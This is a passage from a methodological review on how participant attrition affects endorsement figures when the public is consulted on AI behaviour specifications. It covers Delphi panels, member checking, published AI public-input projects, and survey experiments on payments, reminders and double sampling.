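| Parents and former patients | 244 | 111 | 53 | 48% |
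| Nurses and allied professionals | 53 | 44 | 33 | 75% |
| Doctors | 83 | 74 | 59 | 80% |
| Researchers | 34 | 31 | 28 | 90% |
| All | 414 | 260 | 173 | 67% |

People who took part only in the first round rated 19 of the 104 outcomes differently from people who took part in all three, even after a correction for the number of tests. For 17 of these, the difference would not have changed whether the outcome met the inclusion criteria. Webbe and colleagues took the other two to a final meeting, where 16 people discussed and voted on them.

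Some of these differences may reflect which groups left. Parents and former patients were 59% of the people who started and 31% of those who finished. Their priorities differed from the doctors', with a correlation of only 0.51 between the two groups' average ratings, compared with 0.96 between doctors and researchers. A single percentage for the whole panel would therefore have given parents and former patients less influence as more of them left. Webbe and colleagues avoided this by requiring more than 70% support in every group. A company could likewise report endorsement separately for each kind of contributor, though this would not correct for differences within a group between people who left and people who stayed.

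The timing of the losses suggests that feedback was not the main reason people left. In the first round, before anyone had seen the group's ratings, 37% of those who started did not finish, compared with 16% in the second round and 9% in the third. Webbe and colleagues point to the length of the survey, which took 20 minutes each round, and to parents' caring commitments. People who got past the first round were probably more committed, though, so some of those who left later could still have been discouraged by disagreeing with the group.

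The comparison of ratings can't settle this, because it left out people who had seen the feedback but stopped after answering the second round. Harman and colleagues did compare people who left at that point with those who stayed, but only eight had left. It is plausible that being outnumbered drives people away, but these studies hardly test it.

Asking people why they left does not settle the question either. In *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance*, a panel of ten experts shrank to seven, and those who left mainly cited conflicts with other commitments. That may be true, but people may also give that reason to be polite to the organiser. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of published studies, found that most did not discuss why people dropped out.

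### Return rates and record keeping

Most Delphi studies in medicine keep a large share of their panels for at least one more round. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, collected 31 studies that developed core outcome sets. The share of people invited to the second round of voting who answered ranged from 45% to 100% across studies, and 25 of the studies reached at least 80%. The range was wider for panels of patients and members of the public, from 24% to 94%.

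Return rates were 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional questionnaire items, so a draft with 60 clauses might have a return rate about seven points lower than one with ten. The studies differed in other ways too, so shortening a draft might not have exactly this effect. Return rates were also about four points lower for every 50 extra panel members. This estimate can't be extrapolated to a company with 1,000 contributors, since most of the panels had 50 members or fewer. The largest study in the collection invited 678 people in five panels, and 86% answered.

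Professionals can drop out about as often as patients do. In *Acute otitis externa*, a Delphi study of outer-ear infections, eight of 14 general practitioners and six of ten former patients stayed to the end, whereas all 27 trainee ear, nose and throat specialists did.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep inviting people who miss a round. Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, compared inviting everyone to every round with inviting only those who had answered the previous one. The two approaches produced similar final results among their experts and patients.

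Many studies did not keep or publish the records needed to compare participants who dropped out with those who stayed. Of 15 Delphi studies that Sinha and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported what share of first-round respondents completed the final round. None reported the results for every outcome in every round.

Anonymity can also make the comparison impossible. In *Prioritisation of head, neck, and respiratory outcomes in mucopolysaccharidosis type II*, a study of a rare disease, professionals cast 38 votes in the first round and 15 in the second, but the software hid which votes came from the same person. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, 14 of 21 radiologists continued to the second round. The researchers compared the experience, seniority and location of the two groups and concluded that the losses had probably not altered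 the panel much. They did not compare opinions, and they could not analyse later losses because the later rounds were anonymous.

A company can avoid this by giving each contributor a code that links the two rounds and storing names separately. It could then publish how returners and non-returners answered each first-round question related to a clause, broken down by contributor group.

### Member checking

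Researchers who interview people can misread them, as can the drafters of a specification. One safeguard is to ask the interviewees to check the researcher's work. Some researchers send each person a transcript, which lets interviewees check their words but not the researcher's interpretation. Others discuss their interpretation in a second interview or a group meeting, or send everyone a summary of the findings from all the interviews. The summary is the closest to a drafted specification, because it merges each person's remarks with other people's.

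In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) describe checking their findings with 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The researchers wrote a four-page plain-language summary with interview quotations and blank spaces for comments. In a covering letter, they explained that the results were not final and asked whether participants wanted to change anything.

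Before posting the summary, the researchers asked specialist nurses whether each person was well enough to receive it. Two people had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of the addresses of four. The researchers sent the summary to the other 50, and 28 returned it, which is 56% of those asked but 44% of those interviewed. Sixteen of the 28 wrote substantial comments, eight wrote brief ones and four wrote nothing.

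The people who replied were similar to the others in sex and stage of cancer, but about five years older on average. Nearly all agreed with the findings. The researchers had planned to reanalyse any theme in which participants could not recognise their experience, but found no need to.

Return rates elsewhere vary widely, partly because researchers ask in different ways. *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy* made up to three attempts to contact young people who had been treated for anorexia. *Clinician perspectives on the process of change* sent a short summary to staff at an eating-disorder programme. *Global Health as "umbrella term"* sent an online survey to teachers at German medical schools, and *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* visited older people at home. *Perceptions of Factors Influencing Engagement With Health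 and Well-being Apps* asked only six of its 18 interviewees, picked at random.

| People interviewed | Number | Checked the findings | Share of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder staff | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Older people, visited at home | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Global health teachers | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Melanoma patients | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| Young people treated for anorexia | 15 | 3 | 20% |
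| Interviewees in the study of health apps | 18 | 2 | 11% |

The highest figure is partly due to two of the 12 staff members also being principal investigators of the study. The lowest is low mainly because the researchers asked only six people, but only two of those six replied. Fifteen of the 18 interviewees had said they would like to hear more about the findings. A company therefore shouldn't assume that contributors who ask to see the draft will respond to it.

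Apart from the teachers' study, which does not report how many agreed, these checks produced almost no disagreement. Two of the replies in the melanoma study rejected a statement, and one young person wanted more emphasis on a particular point. One would expect so little disagreement if the summaries were accurate, but also if people who disliked a summary did not reply.

### Whether silence means agreement

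Interviewees who find a serious error have a reason to write back, especially when the letter invites corrections, and some do. In the study of older people, the researchers also sent each participant a summary after each of three interviews, and one woman objected that they had misinterpreted her. The paper reports that participants otherwise had no remarks. If all the others had read their summaries, their lack of remarks would be some evidence that the summaries contained no glaring mistakes.

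Birt and colleagues are more cautious, holding that missing replies limit what researchers can claim about their findings. They acknowledge that it is hard to learn why people did not take part. They also warn that someone who cannot find her own experience in a summary may be left "feeling isolated and unheard". Such a person might well not reply, so a poor summary could also cause nonresponse.

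Silence is evidence of agreement only if people who agree are more likely to stay silent than people who object. If half of those who like a draft and half of those who dislike it don't reply, the people who don't reply have the same mix of opinions as those who do, so their silence isn't evidence either way. Whether a developer may treat silence as consent is a separate, normative question.

Even agreement can be misleading. Birt and colleagues cite Sue Estroff, who suggested in 1995 that patients may accept whatever a researcher says about them, just as they accept a doctor's decisions. The melanoma summary may have encouraged this by presenting a statement and then asking "Do you agree?" A company that asks contributors about its own draft could create the same pressure to agree.

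Asking in person may raise the return rate, but it can also increase the pressure to agree. Of the older people visited at home, eight missed the final check because they were ill, had died or had lost contact with the researchers. None is recorded as having refused. All 25 who took part recognised themselves in the researchers' descriptions. Birt and colleagues note that interviewees may find it hard to contradict a researcher sitting in front of them. People can object more easily by email, but they can also more easily leave the request unanswered.

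### Differences from a ratification round

Delphi panels consist mostly of people with expert knowledge and often a professional interest in the result. Only 18 of the 72 panels that Gargon and colleagues examined were made up of patients and members of the public. Harman and colleagues surveyed parents and children only once, and just 51 of the 235 eligible completed the survey. In the rare-disease study, only seven parents voted in the first round, so the researchers dropped families from the survey.

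Delphi panellists also rate statements to choose among them, and they see the ones that others rated poorly, at least until the researchers remove them. Contributors to a specification may see only the principles that the drafters kept, so they could endorse every clause without learning that the principle they cared about most had been left out.

Member checking involves members of the public more often, but its samples are tiny. When three people reply, one different answer changes the result by 33 percentage points. Interviewees have also usually talked with a researcher, which may make them more willing to help than someone who once filled in a web form. *The dual meaning of trustworthiness* notes that member checking has become common in qualitative research, although its tangible benefits remain unclear.

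Participants in the two practices also answer different questions from those in a ratification round. A melanoma patient who confirms that a summary matches her experience does not commit herself to any rule. A contributor might agree that a draft accurately reports what most people said and still oppose it, perhaps because she was in the minority. A company that wants to know both whether the draft reflects the contributions and whether the contributor endorses it has to ask about each separately.

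## AI projects: what their endorsement figures count

Since 2023, several projects have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave and then published a percentage that measures some kind of agreement. These percentages count different people and different judgments. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a map of people's values and found that 89% of participants accepted the outcome. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, recontacted participants from OpenAI's work on the Model Spec and had them rank new chatbot responses.

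| Project | Published figure | People behind it | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | 75–81% support | About 1,000 recruits for each policy | A finished policy |
| Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 | 89% acceptance | Participants; number not reported | The place of their own value |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 80% agreement | About 1,000 contributors | Chatbot responses |
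| Bell and colleagues, 2026 | 80% preference | 51 new recruits | Two competing constitutions |
| Hitzig and colleagues, 2026 | Just over 60% of choices predicted | 685 returners and 297 new recruits | Chatbot responses |

In all five projects, the researchers either showed the finished document to newly recruited people or asked contributors about something else, so no identified group of contributors judged the document.

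### Votes on raw statements

Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, most of which other participants had written. The list grew to 275 statements, and each person voted on an average of 34, or about an eighth of them.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles that the researchers produced by selecting, merging and rewording statements. The researchers describe a process that went from voting to drafting to training, with no step in which participants saw the list.

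Some of the 75 principles would have been worth showing to participants. Under one, the model should choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Under another, it should choose the response that is "most acceptable", without any indication of to whom. A third combines two statements, one that the AI should answer users' questions thoughtfully and truthfully, and another that it should help with information honestly. A participant may have voted on one of these statements, both or neither, but nobody voted on the combination.

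This constitution therefore has no endorsement share. The researchers measured agreement only with the statements. Their polarisation index is 1 minus the gap between the share of votes that agree and the share that disagree. A statement with 85% agreement and 10% disagreement scores 0.25, which was the median. A ratification round could have tested their suggestion that such low polarisation makes subgroups less likely to feel unrepresented and so reject the principles.

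A second request to participants would have been awkward to organise. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no names and identified people only by a random code. They had recruited through a survey company, PureSpectrum, so the request would probably have had to go through that company, provided it could still match the codes to its members.

### Agreement with a model's reading of the Model Spec

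OpenAI's figure of about 80% is how often, on average, participants' rankings of responses agreed with a reasoning model's. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one, but did not review the Model Spec itself. The reasoning model ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec.

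The 80% figure is a share of judgments, so it does not mean that 80% of people endorse the Model Spec. The average would be the same if everyone agreed with the model on four comparisons out of five, or if four people in five always agreed with it and the fifth never did. If agreement means choosing the same response in a pair, two random rankings would agree half the time.

The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text. The figure might also have been higher for routine requests, because OpenAI picked prompts on which people could reasonably disagree. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content,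 sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used these gaps to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In the automated version, a model generated changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher suggested changes after reading the responses, and a model classified participants' written reasons as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each change. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation.

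Using a model to judge what participants would support resembles how survey researchers fill in missing answers. Survey researchers can check their predictions against the answers of people who did reply, but OpenAI could not do this because it had no participants' opinions of the proposed changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant.

### Contributors who came back to rank new responses

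Hitzig and colleagues do report how many people returned. In the original study, participants had also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, such as whether it should present both sides, and could add their own. The researchers used language models and human review to narrow these down, usually to four per prompt. They then tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted which of several new responses people would prefer.

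For this test, about 68% of the original participants came back (685 of roughly 1,000), and 297 people from 31 countries joined for the first time. The return rate is within the 60–80% range expected, based on election panels, for a gap of a few months. The exact gap is not public, but it was less than a year, because the original prompts were based on the February 2025 Model Spec and the follow-up results appeared in January 2026.

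Some of the people who did not return may not have been eligible to. Hitzig and colleagues do not report how many people they invited. The follow-up used only 140 of the 986 prompts, and returners saw only prompts they had worked on before. If the researchers had picked the 140 at random, someone who had originally reviewed five prompts would have had a 47% chance of having seen none of them, compared with about 5% for someone who had reviewed 20. People who did the least work in the first round were therefore the most likely to be ineligible for the second.

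The scores predicted slightly more than 60% of choices between two responses, both among returners and among new participants. This is mildly reassuring about the criteria, but it does not show that the returners were typical of the original group. The comparison includes only people who agreed to take part in the follow-up, so it leaves out the 300 or so original participants who did not return. OpenAI has first-round rankings and ratings for all the original participants, so it could compare returners with non-returners directly.

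The returners ranked responses and were not asked to approve the shortened lists of criteria. Those lists leave a lot out. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the final list of four omits both a criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it and one to include the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shortened lists often reflect the dominant views in their sample. Perhaps one more question per prompt would have let the 685 returners say whether each list still represented what they had asked for.

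### Showing people where their value ended up

Klingefjord and colleagues ran something closer to a ratification round. They recruited 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should pay attention to in its answer, and summarised their view in a "values card".

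The system merged cards that expressed the same value. Participants also read short stories, written by a language model, about someone who moves from one value to another. They voted on whether that person had become wiser. If most of them thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows. The typical participant spent 15 minutes on the process.

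The researchers then asked participants about the results, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Each participant also saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position on the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many people answered either question, and they say only that the questions came after participation. At least part of the checking of merged cards happened during the interview, because the system showed people an existing card as soon as it found a match. But the graph was not final until all 500 people had taken part, so anyone who joined early must have seen their value's final position later. This suggests that the researchers contacted at least some participants a second time and could have lost some of them.

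If all 500 participants answered, an 89% share means about 445 accepted their value's position. If only 250 answered, about 222 accepted it, or 44% of all participants. An 89% share guarantees a majority of all 500 only if at least 281 people answered.

It is also unclear who the 89% are. In the main text, they are a share of all the participants who were asked about the position of their own value. In an appendix, they are a share of the participants whose value others had judged less wise, who were asked whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. In the abstract, they are the participants who thought the whole graph was fair.

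The difference matters because people whose value came out on top had little reason to object. If 40% of respondents were in that position and all of them accepted the result, 89% acceptance overall would mean 82% among the rest. That would still be high, but weaker evidence that people accept being outvoted. None of the versions measures endorsement of the full graph, since each participant was asked about at most three of its 85 values.

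A participant may endorse a card only on a condition that the card does not include. In one published interview, a participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everybody, although the researchers had designed the graph as a target for training models. When asked again whether the card was accurate, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding her condition to the card.

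### New recruits judging a finished text

In 2023, Konya and colleagues collected direct votes on finished policies, but from people they had recruited for the purpose. They wrote three policies for AI assistants, each based on a series of online discussions.

| Policy | First discussion | Second discussion | Final vote | Support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 people | 250 people | 1,000 people | 75% | 70% |
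| Wars and conflicts | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 78% | 72% |

People in the first discussion supplied the ideas, and people in the second commented on a draft. The support figures come only from the final vote. Konya and colleagues do not report whether anyone took part more than once, so some voters may also have joined an earlier discussion, but there is no separate figure for them.

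About 90% of the recruits for each discussion completed it, so dropout adds little uncertainty about how many recruits supported a policy. If 900 of 1,000 recruits voted on the medical policy and 75% of them supported it, support among all 1,000 was between 68% and 78%, whatever the other 100 thought.

The bigger problem was that the people who joined were unusually enthusiastic about AI. Konya and colleagues found far more enthusiasts in their sample than in a Pew Research Center survey of the US public. The figures here are for the final vote on medical advice.

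| Attitude to AI | US public | Participants | Supported the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

Weighting the three groups to match the public lowers support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues likewise estimate that true support could be up to ten points lower than they measured. Both calculations assume that worried people who join a study on AI think like worried people who do not.

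Participants also rated the process itself. In the first discussions, 78% expected the organisers to use their contributions appropriately. The policies did not exist yet, so this was a forecast, and the organisers did not describe going back to ask whether it had come true. The share who trusted the process rose from 69% in the first discussions to 76% in the second and 82% in the final votes. The organisers recruited a separate sample each time, so the rise may only reflect who was answering and what they had just seen, rather than growing trust.

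The order of the questions also affected support. Konya and colleagues asked voters whether they supported a policy, then asked again after the voters had rated its clauses one by one. Support was higher the second time in every case. Reading the clauses closely may have persuaded people, and they may also have wanted to be consistent after approving most of them.

Bell and colleagues likewise recruited new people for their 2026 evaluation, which compared a constitution based on people's stated values and reasons with one that a model inferred from their choices alone. Their published percentages leave out ties. On whether a diverse community could reasonably accept each document, 25 people favoured the first, 10 the second, and 16 rated them equally. The published figure is 71%, which is 25 of the 35 people who had a preference, but the share of all 51 is 49%. On moral grounding, only six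 people rated the documents equally, so including them lowers the figure less, from 96% to 84%.

Leaving out ties is reasonable when measuring which of two documents people prefer. It would be misleading in a ratification round, where the group whose endorsement the company wants to report includes people with no clear opinion. Preferring a document is also a weaker judgment than endorsing it, because someone can prefer one of two constitutions and dislike both.

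*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll about chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers recorded participants' opinions before and after they deliberated. If a developer later used the results to write a specification, the participants would not have voted on that text.

### Bridging support

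Overall support can hide a group that rejects a policy. If 90% of the public belongs to groups where 80% approve and the remaining 10% belongs to a group where only 30% do, overall support is still 75%. Konya and colleagues therefore also report bridging support, which is the lowest support in any demographic group. With s₁ to sₙ as the support in each of n groups:

bridging support = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

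They calculated it across 19 overlapping groups, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Support for the vaccine policy was lowest among Republicans, at 72%. The overall figure of 78% didn't show the gap between Republicans and Democrats, who were at 87%, but most people in both parties supported the policy.

Konya and colleagues chose the categories so that each group had at least 100 people. If support in a group is s and a random sample of n members answers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 70% support and 100 people, this is 4.6 percentage points.

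### Why attrition makes bridging support fragile

If a company has 50 contributors from a small religious minority and 20% of them return for the ratification round, it gets ten answers. At 70% support, the standard error is about 14 points, and one person changing their mind moves the group's figure by 10 points. Even if the ten are a random sample from a population in which 70% approve, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will endorse the draft and a 15% chance that nine or more will.

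Taking the lowest of several such figures makes the problem worse, because the lowest is often low by chance. Suppose the company has ten separate groups of this size, and true support is 70% in each. The chance that at least one group will show support of 50% or less is about 80%, so the company would probably report a serious division among its contributors when none exists. Comparing more groups would reduce the expected lowest figure further, even if no one's opinion changed.

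Attrition can also push the figure up if opponents are less likely to return. Suppose 25 of the 50 contributors support the draft and 25 oppose it, but only eight supporters and two opponents return. Support among returners is then 80%, and the group most opposed to the draft may no longer have the lowest figure. The problem would be hard to see in the company's overall result, because if these ten people are among 400 returners, a 30-point error in their group changes overall support by less than one point.

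Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the group's endorsement figure is nearly useless for estimating support among all 50 contributors. If seven of the ten people who returned endorse the draft, overall support could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

Weighting by group does not help either, because all ten returners would get the same weight and support within the group would stay at 70%. Weighting by first-round opinions could change that figure, but ten people are too few to divide much further.

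The company could merge small groups until each has at least 100 returners, but with 400 returners in total, it could have at most four separate groups of that size. Merging also hides differences between the groups it combines. Konya and colleagues divided participants by race into white, Black and other, so low support among Hispanic or Asian participants specifically could not show up in the bridging figure. Hispanic people made up only 7% of their sample, compared with 19% of the US population.

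Konya and colleagues also propose a more flexible measure, an average in which groups with low support count for more. The weight of each group is:

weight = e^(α × (b − a)) × s^β

Here a is support in the group, b is the lowest support in any group, and s is now the group's share of the population. The developer chooses α and β. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives ordinary overall support, while a very large α with β at 0 gives bridging support.

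For example, suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another support a draft, and the first group makes up 90% of the public and the second 10%. Overall support is 77% and bridging support is 50%. With α and β at 0, both groups count equally, which gives 65%. If attrition causes a 14-point error in the smaller group's figure, overall support changes by 1.4 points, the equally weighted figure by 7, and bridging support by up to 14. A developer can make the measure less sensitive to missing replies, but only by giving less weight to the small group that bridging support is meant to protect.

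Alternatively, a company can recruit more people from small groups at the start. If 20% of a group returns, the company needs 500 contributors from that group to get 100 back, and the 400 who don't return may still disagree with those who do.

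## Experiments on raising return rates and reaching those who do not reply

A company may try to bring back more of its existing contributors instead of recruiting more people. Survey researchers have tested ways to do this by randomly giving panel members different payments, reminders or questionnaires. They usually report how many more people answered, but for an endorsement figure it matters more whether the extra people make the returners more like the original group. Wagner and colleagues note that researchers understand much less about how payment affects the mix of people who take part and the resulting estimates.

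### Payment in advance or afterwards

Organisers can send money with the invitation or promise payment on completion. In one-off surveys, money sent in advance usually raises response rates more, perhaps because people feel they should return the favour. The evidence from panels is mixed.

*The Wave 6 NEPS Adult Study Incentive Experiment* (Kretschmer and Müller, 2017) describes a test on 12,280 members of a German panel about education. Members had been receiving €20 after each interview. The organisers sent a random half of them €10 with the invitation and the other €10 after the interview. In that half, 80% took part, compared with 78% of the others.

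The gain was larger among people with little education, who had been more likely to drop out. Among those with a lower or middle school certificate and no vocational training, participation rose from 65% to 73%. Among university graduates it rose from 82% to 84%. The payment therefore made the sample slightly more balanced as well as larger. However, participation fell from 78% to 57% among people with no qualifications, though there were only 116 of them.

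In the same experiment, the money raised participation by 12 percentage points among earlier dropouts whose last contact in the previous wave had been an appointment that never led to an interview. Participation also rose among those who had refused, but by less than three points, which could be chance. A company might likewise find that money brings back contributors who were too busy more easily than those who object to something.

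A payment that recruits people well can also make them harder to keep in a study. *Effects of Changing the Incentive Strategy on Panel Performance* (Décieux, Zinn and Ette, 2025) reports on a survey of Ukrainian refugees in Germany. In the first wave, the organisers sent a random half of the sample €5 in advance and promised the other half €10 on completion. Six months later, they promised everyone €10.

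| | €10 promised | €5 in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first wave | 29% | 33% |
| Agreed to further contact, of those who answered | 91% | 86% |
| Answered the second wave, of those who agreed | 70% | 61% |
| Answered both waves, of everyone invited | 19% | 17% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives return rates of about 64% and 52%. The advance payment may have attracted people with little interest in the survey, or recipients may have been disappointed not to get one in the second wave. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group received money in advance both times, and the two first-wave payments also differed in size. The two groups ended up with a similar mix of ages, sexes and marital statuses.

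Earlier experiments summarised by Décieux and colleagues also produced conflicting results. One three-wave study found that promised payments retained more people, and another found that advance payments reduced attrition at every wave. A company that pays contributors in the first round could reasonably keep the same arrangement for ratification unless it has tested a change.

### Larger payments for likely dropouts

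An organiser can predict who will drop out and offer more money only to them. Beste, Frodermann and colleagues (2023, *Case Prioritization in a Panel Survey*) did this in PASS, a German household panel. They trained a machine-learning model on ten earlier waves and used it to rank households that had answered the previous wave by how likely they were to respond again. The best predictor was the number of contact attempts a household had needed last time. Households in the upper half received the usual €10 per person in advance, while a random part of the lower half received €20 per person.

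The larger payment raised participation from 62% to 69% among households assigned to telephone interviews, and from 61% to 66% among those assigned to in-person interviews. Its effect was no stronger among the households least likely to answer than among others in the lower half.

Beste and colleagues then simulated the final sample as if every household in the lower half had received €20, and as if none had. In the telephone sample, the average income of participating households would have been €179 too high without the larger payments and €141 too high with them. Across the telephone and in-person samples, the payments reduced bias in eight comparisons and increased it in three. Bias in people's satisfaction with their living standard fell by 20% in the telephone sample but rose by 64% in the in-person sample, although the pandemic had interrupted the in-person interviews. The payments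 therefore helped on balance, but an organiser could not have relied on them to reduce bias in a particular opinion.

Larger payments may raise return rates less in a ratification round than in a long-running panel. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which larger payments helped only among people who had missed the previous wave. Every contributor has, by definition, completed the previous round. But the PASS households had also completed their previous wave, and the money did raise their response.

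### Reminders and telephone calls

Additional reminders generally increase response, but their effect depends on how they are sent. Wagner and colleagues describe two British experiments. In one, adding emails to postal letters did not raise participation but led more people to answer online. In the other, text messages had no overall effect but raised response among people under 35 and people who had answered irregularly before. Since young people often drop out of panels, text messages could make a sample more balanced without making it much larger.

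Telephone calls had a clearer effect in a French online panel. *Give them a call!* (Palat, Elie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,919 panel members, randomly divided into two groups. Both groups received email reminders, but in one group staff also phoned people who had missed at least one of the previous two surveys and had not yet answered the current one.

| Previous surveys | Email only | Email and telephone |
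|---|---|---|
| Answered the last one | 90% | 90% |
| Missed the last one | 45% | 63% |
| Missed the last two | 28% | 44% |

Staff did not call people who had answered the last survey, so the lack of effect in the first row is expected. These people made up most of the panel, and the overall response rate rose only from 83% to 85%. Each additional response cost about €6 in staff time. Palat and colleagues did not test whether the additional respondents held different opinions from those who answered without a call.

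The French results apply only loosely to contributors who have taken part once, but they suggest that phone calls can recover a substantial share of people who ignore emails, if the company has their numbers.

### Length, content and feedback

Shorter questionnaires usually have higher response rates, and fewer people take part in an online survey when the invitation says it is long. The pattern is less regular in panels. Wagner and colleagues cite one study in which participation rose with interview length up to about two hours. They also cite an app experiment in which short surveys every two weeks kept more people than full-length surveys every four weeks. That experiment changed both length and frequency, so it cannot separate their effects.

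Whether people return for a second round may depend more on how burdensome they found the first than on how many minutes it took. In data that Wagner and colleagues present, 72% of people who had not felt burdened by the first wave answered the second, compared with 52% of those who had felt somewhat or very burdened. These data are observational, so feeling burdened may not have caused the gap, but the gap is consistent with Frankel and Hillygus's finding that people who disliked their first interview were more likely to drop out.

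Saskia Bartholomäus observed in a 2024 conference abstract that neither paying participants nor shortening the questionnaire seems to resolve nonresponse bias in political surveys. *Varying the content of political science surveys to improve the survey experience* (Bartholomäus and Gummer, 2026) reports two later experiments in which some people received a purely political questionnaire and others received one that also covered different topics. The varied questionnaire reduced the difference in nonresponse between politically engaged and disengaged people, which is the kind of improvement an endorsement figure needs.

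An experiment in another German panel in August 2023 tested more interesting content, shorter questionnaires and higher payments. The project summary, MZES's *Prediction-based Adaptive Designs for Panel Surveys*, reports that more interesting content and higher payments reduced nonresponse, but mentions no such effect for shorter questionnaires.

A company can't change what its draft is about, but it could show each contributor the clause closest to what they wrote about first. This might keep people reading, but it might also make them more favourable to later clauses, so the company would need to test the order on a random half of contributors.

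The nearest evidence on whether telling contributors what happened to their answers brings them back comes from newsletters about a study's activities and findings. According to Wagner and colleagues, some experiments found no significant gain from them. Newsletters written for particular groups, such as young or busy people, did better. In one study, women responded to newsletters more than men did, which widened an existing gap between them. Newsletters carry general news, so a message explaining what the drafters did with a contributor's own suggestion could have a stronger effect, but it could also put off people whose suggestions were rejected.

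### Return rates on paid online platforms

Members of paid platforms such as Prolific, where Konya and colleagues recruited, can be easy to recruit again. *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* reports on 331 people who completed a survey about vaccination in 2018. About a year later, 254 of them (77%) completed a second survey, most within 24 hours after it opened. Older people and women were more likely to return.

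Of the 77 people who did not return, 69 were no longer active on Prolific. Among those still active, 97% answered. A company that recruits through Prolific should therefore record how many contributors were still active when it sent the request, because most of those who don't reply might have become inactive before they could see the draft.

Return rates are much higher when the gap between rounds is shorter. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment that asked 1,798 people on Prolific to complete five sessions one, two or four weeks apart. All five sessions were completed by 80% of people with one-week gaps and 50% with four-week gaps. If each of the four follow-ups lost the same proportion of people, about 95% returned each time with one-week gaps and 84% with four-week gaps. These rates per follow-up are the appropriate comparison for a company that runs a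 single follow-up.

The same experiment varied pay independently of the gap. Some people received £6 an hour, some £9, and some £9 plus a bonus for completing everything. Pay had no significant effect on retention, although it has mattered more in some experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Experience with the platform best predicted who stayed. A ratification round on Prolific could therefore over-represent people who complete many studies, even if they match the full group of contributors on age and sex. The company could check this by recording how many studies each contributor had completed by the first round.

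Follow-ups on Mechanical Turk have had broadly similar return rates. In *Using Mechanical Turk to Collect Longitudinal Data*, Chandler, Litman and Robinson examined 176 follow-up tasks with 34,766 participants and found that about 70% returned in the short term.

Given these figures, a company that uses a paid platform and moves quickly could plausibly get a return rate of 70% or more. At 70%, 300 of 1,000 contributors would still not reply.

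### Pursuing a random few of the silent

A company can concentrate its follow-up on a few of the people who haven't replied, rather than trying a little harder with all of them. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in 1946. In their method, now called double sampling, researchers send everyone a cheap questionnaire and then send interviewers to a random selection of those who didn't reply. An excerpt republished as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004) sets out the problem of how many questionnaires and interviews to use to reach a required precision at the lowest cost.

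In the invented ratification round, 400 of 1,000 contributors returned and 320 of them endorsed the draft. Suppose the company picks 60 of the 600 non-returners at random and writes to them, phones them and offers them money until all 60 have answered. If 32 of them (53%) endorse the draft, the company can estimate that about 320 of the 600 would. With M for endorsement among the people pursued, r for the return rate and R for endorsement among the original returners:

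estimated endorsement = r × R + (1 − r) × M = 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 53.3% = 64%

This is the true figure in the example. Weighting on political interest missed it by six points. Double sampling doesn't assume that people with equal political interest think alike. Singh and Kumar (2009) explain in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* that the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is unbiased, which means it would average out to the true value if the company could repeat the random selection many times.

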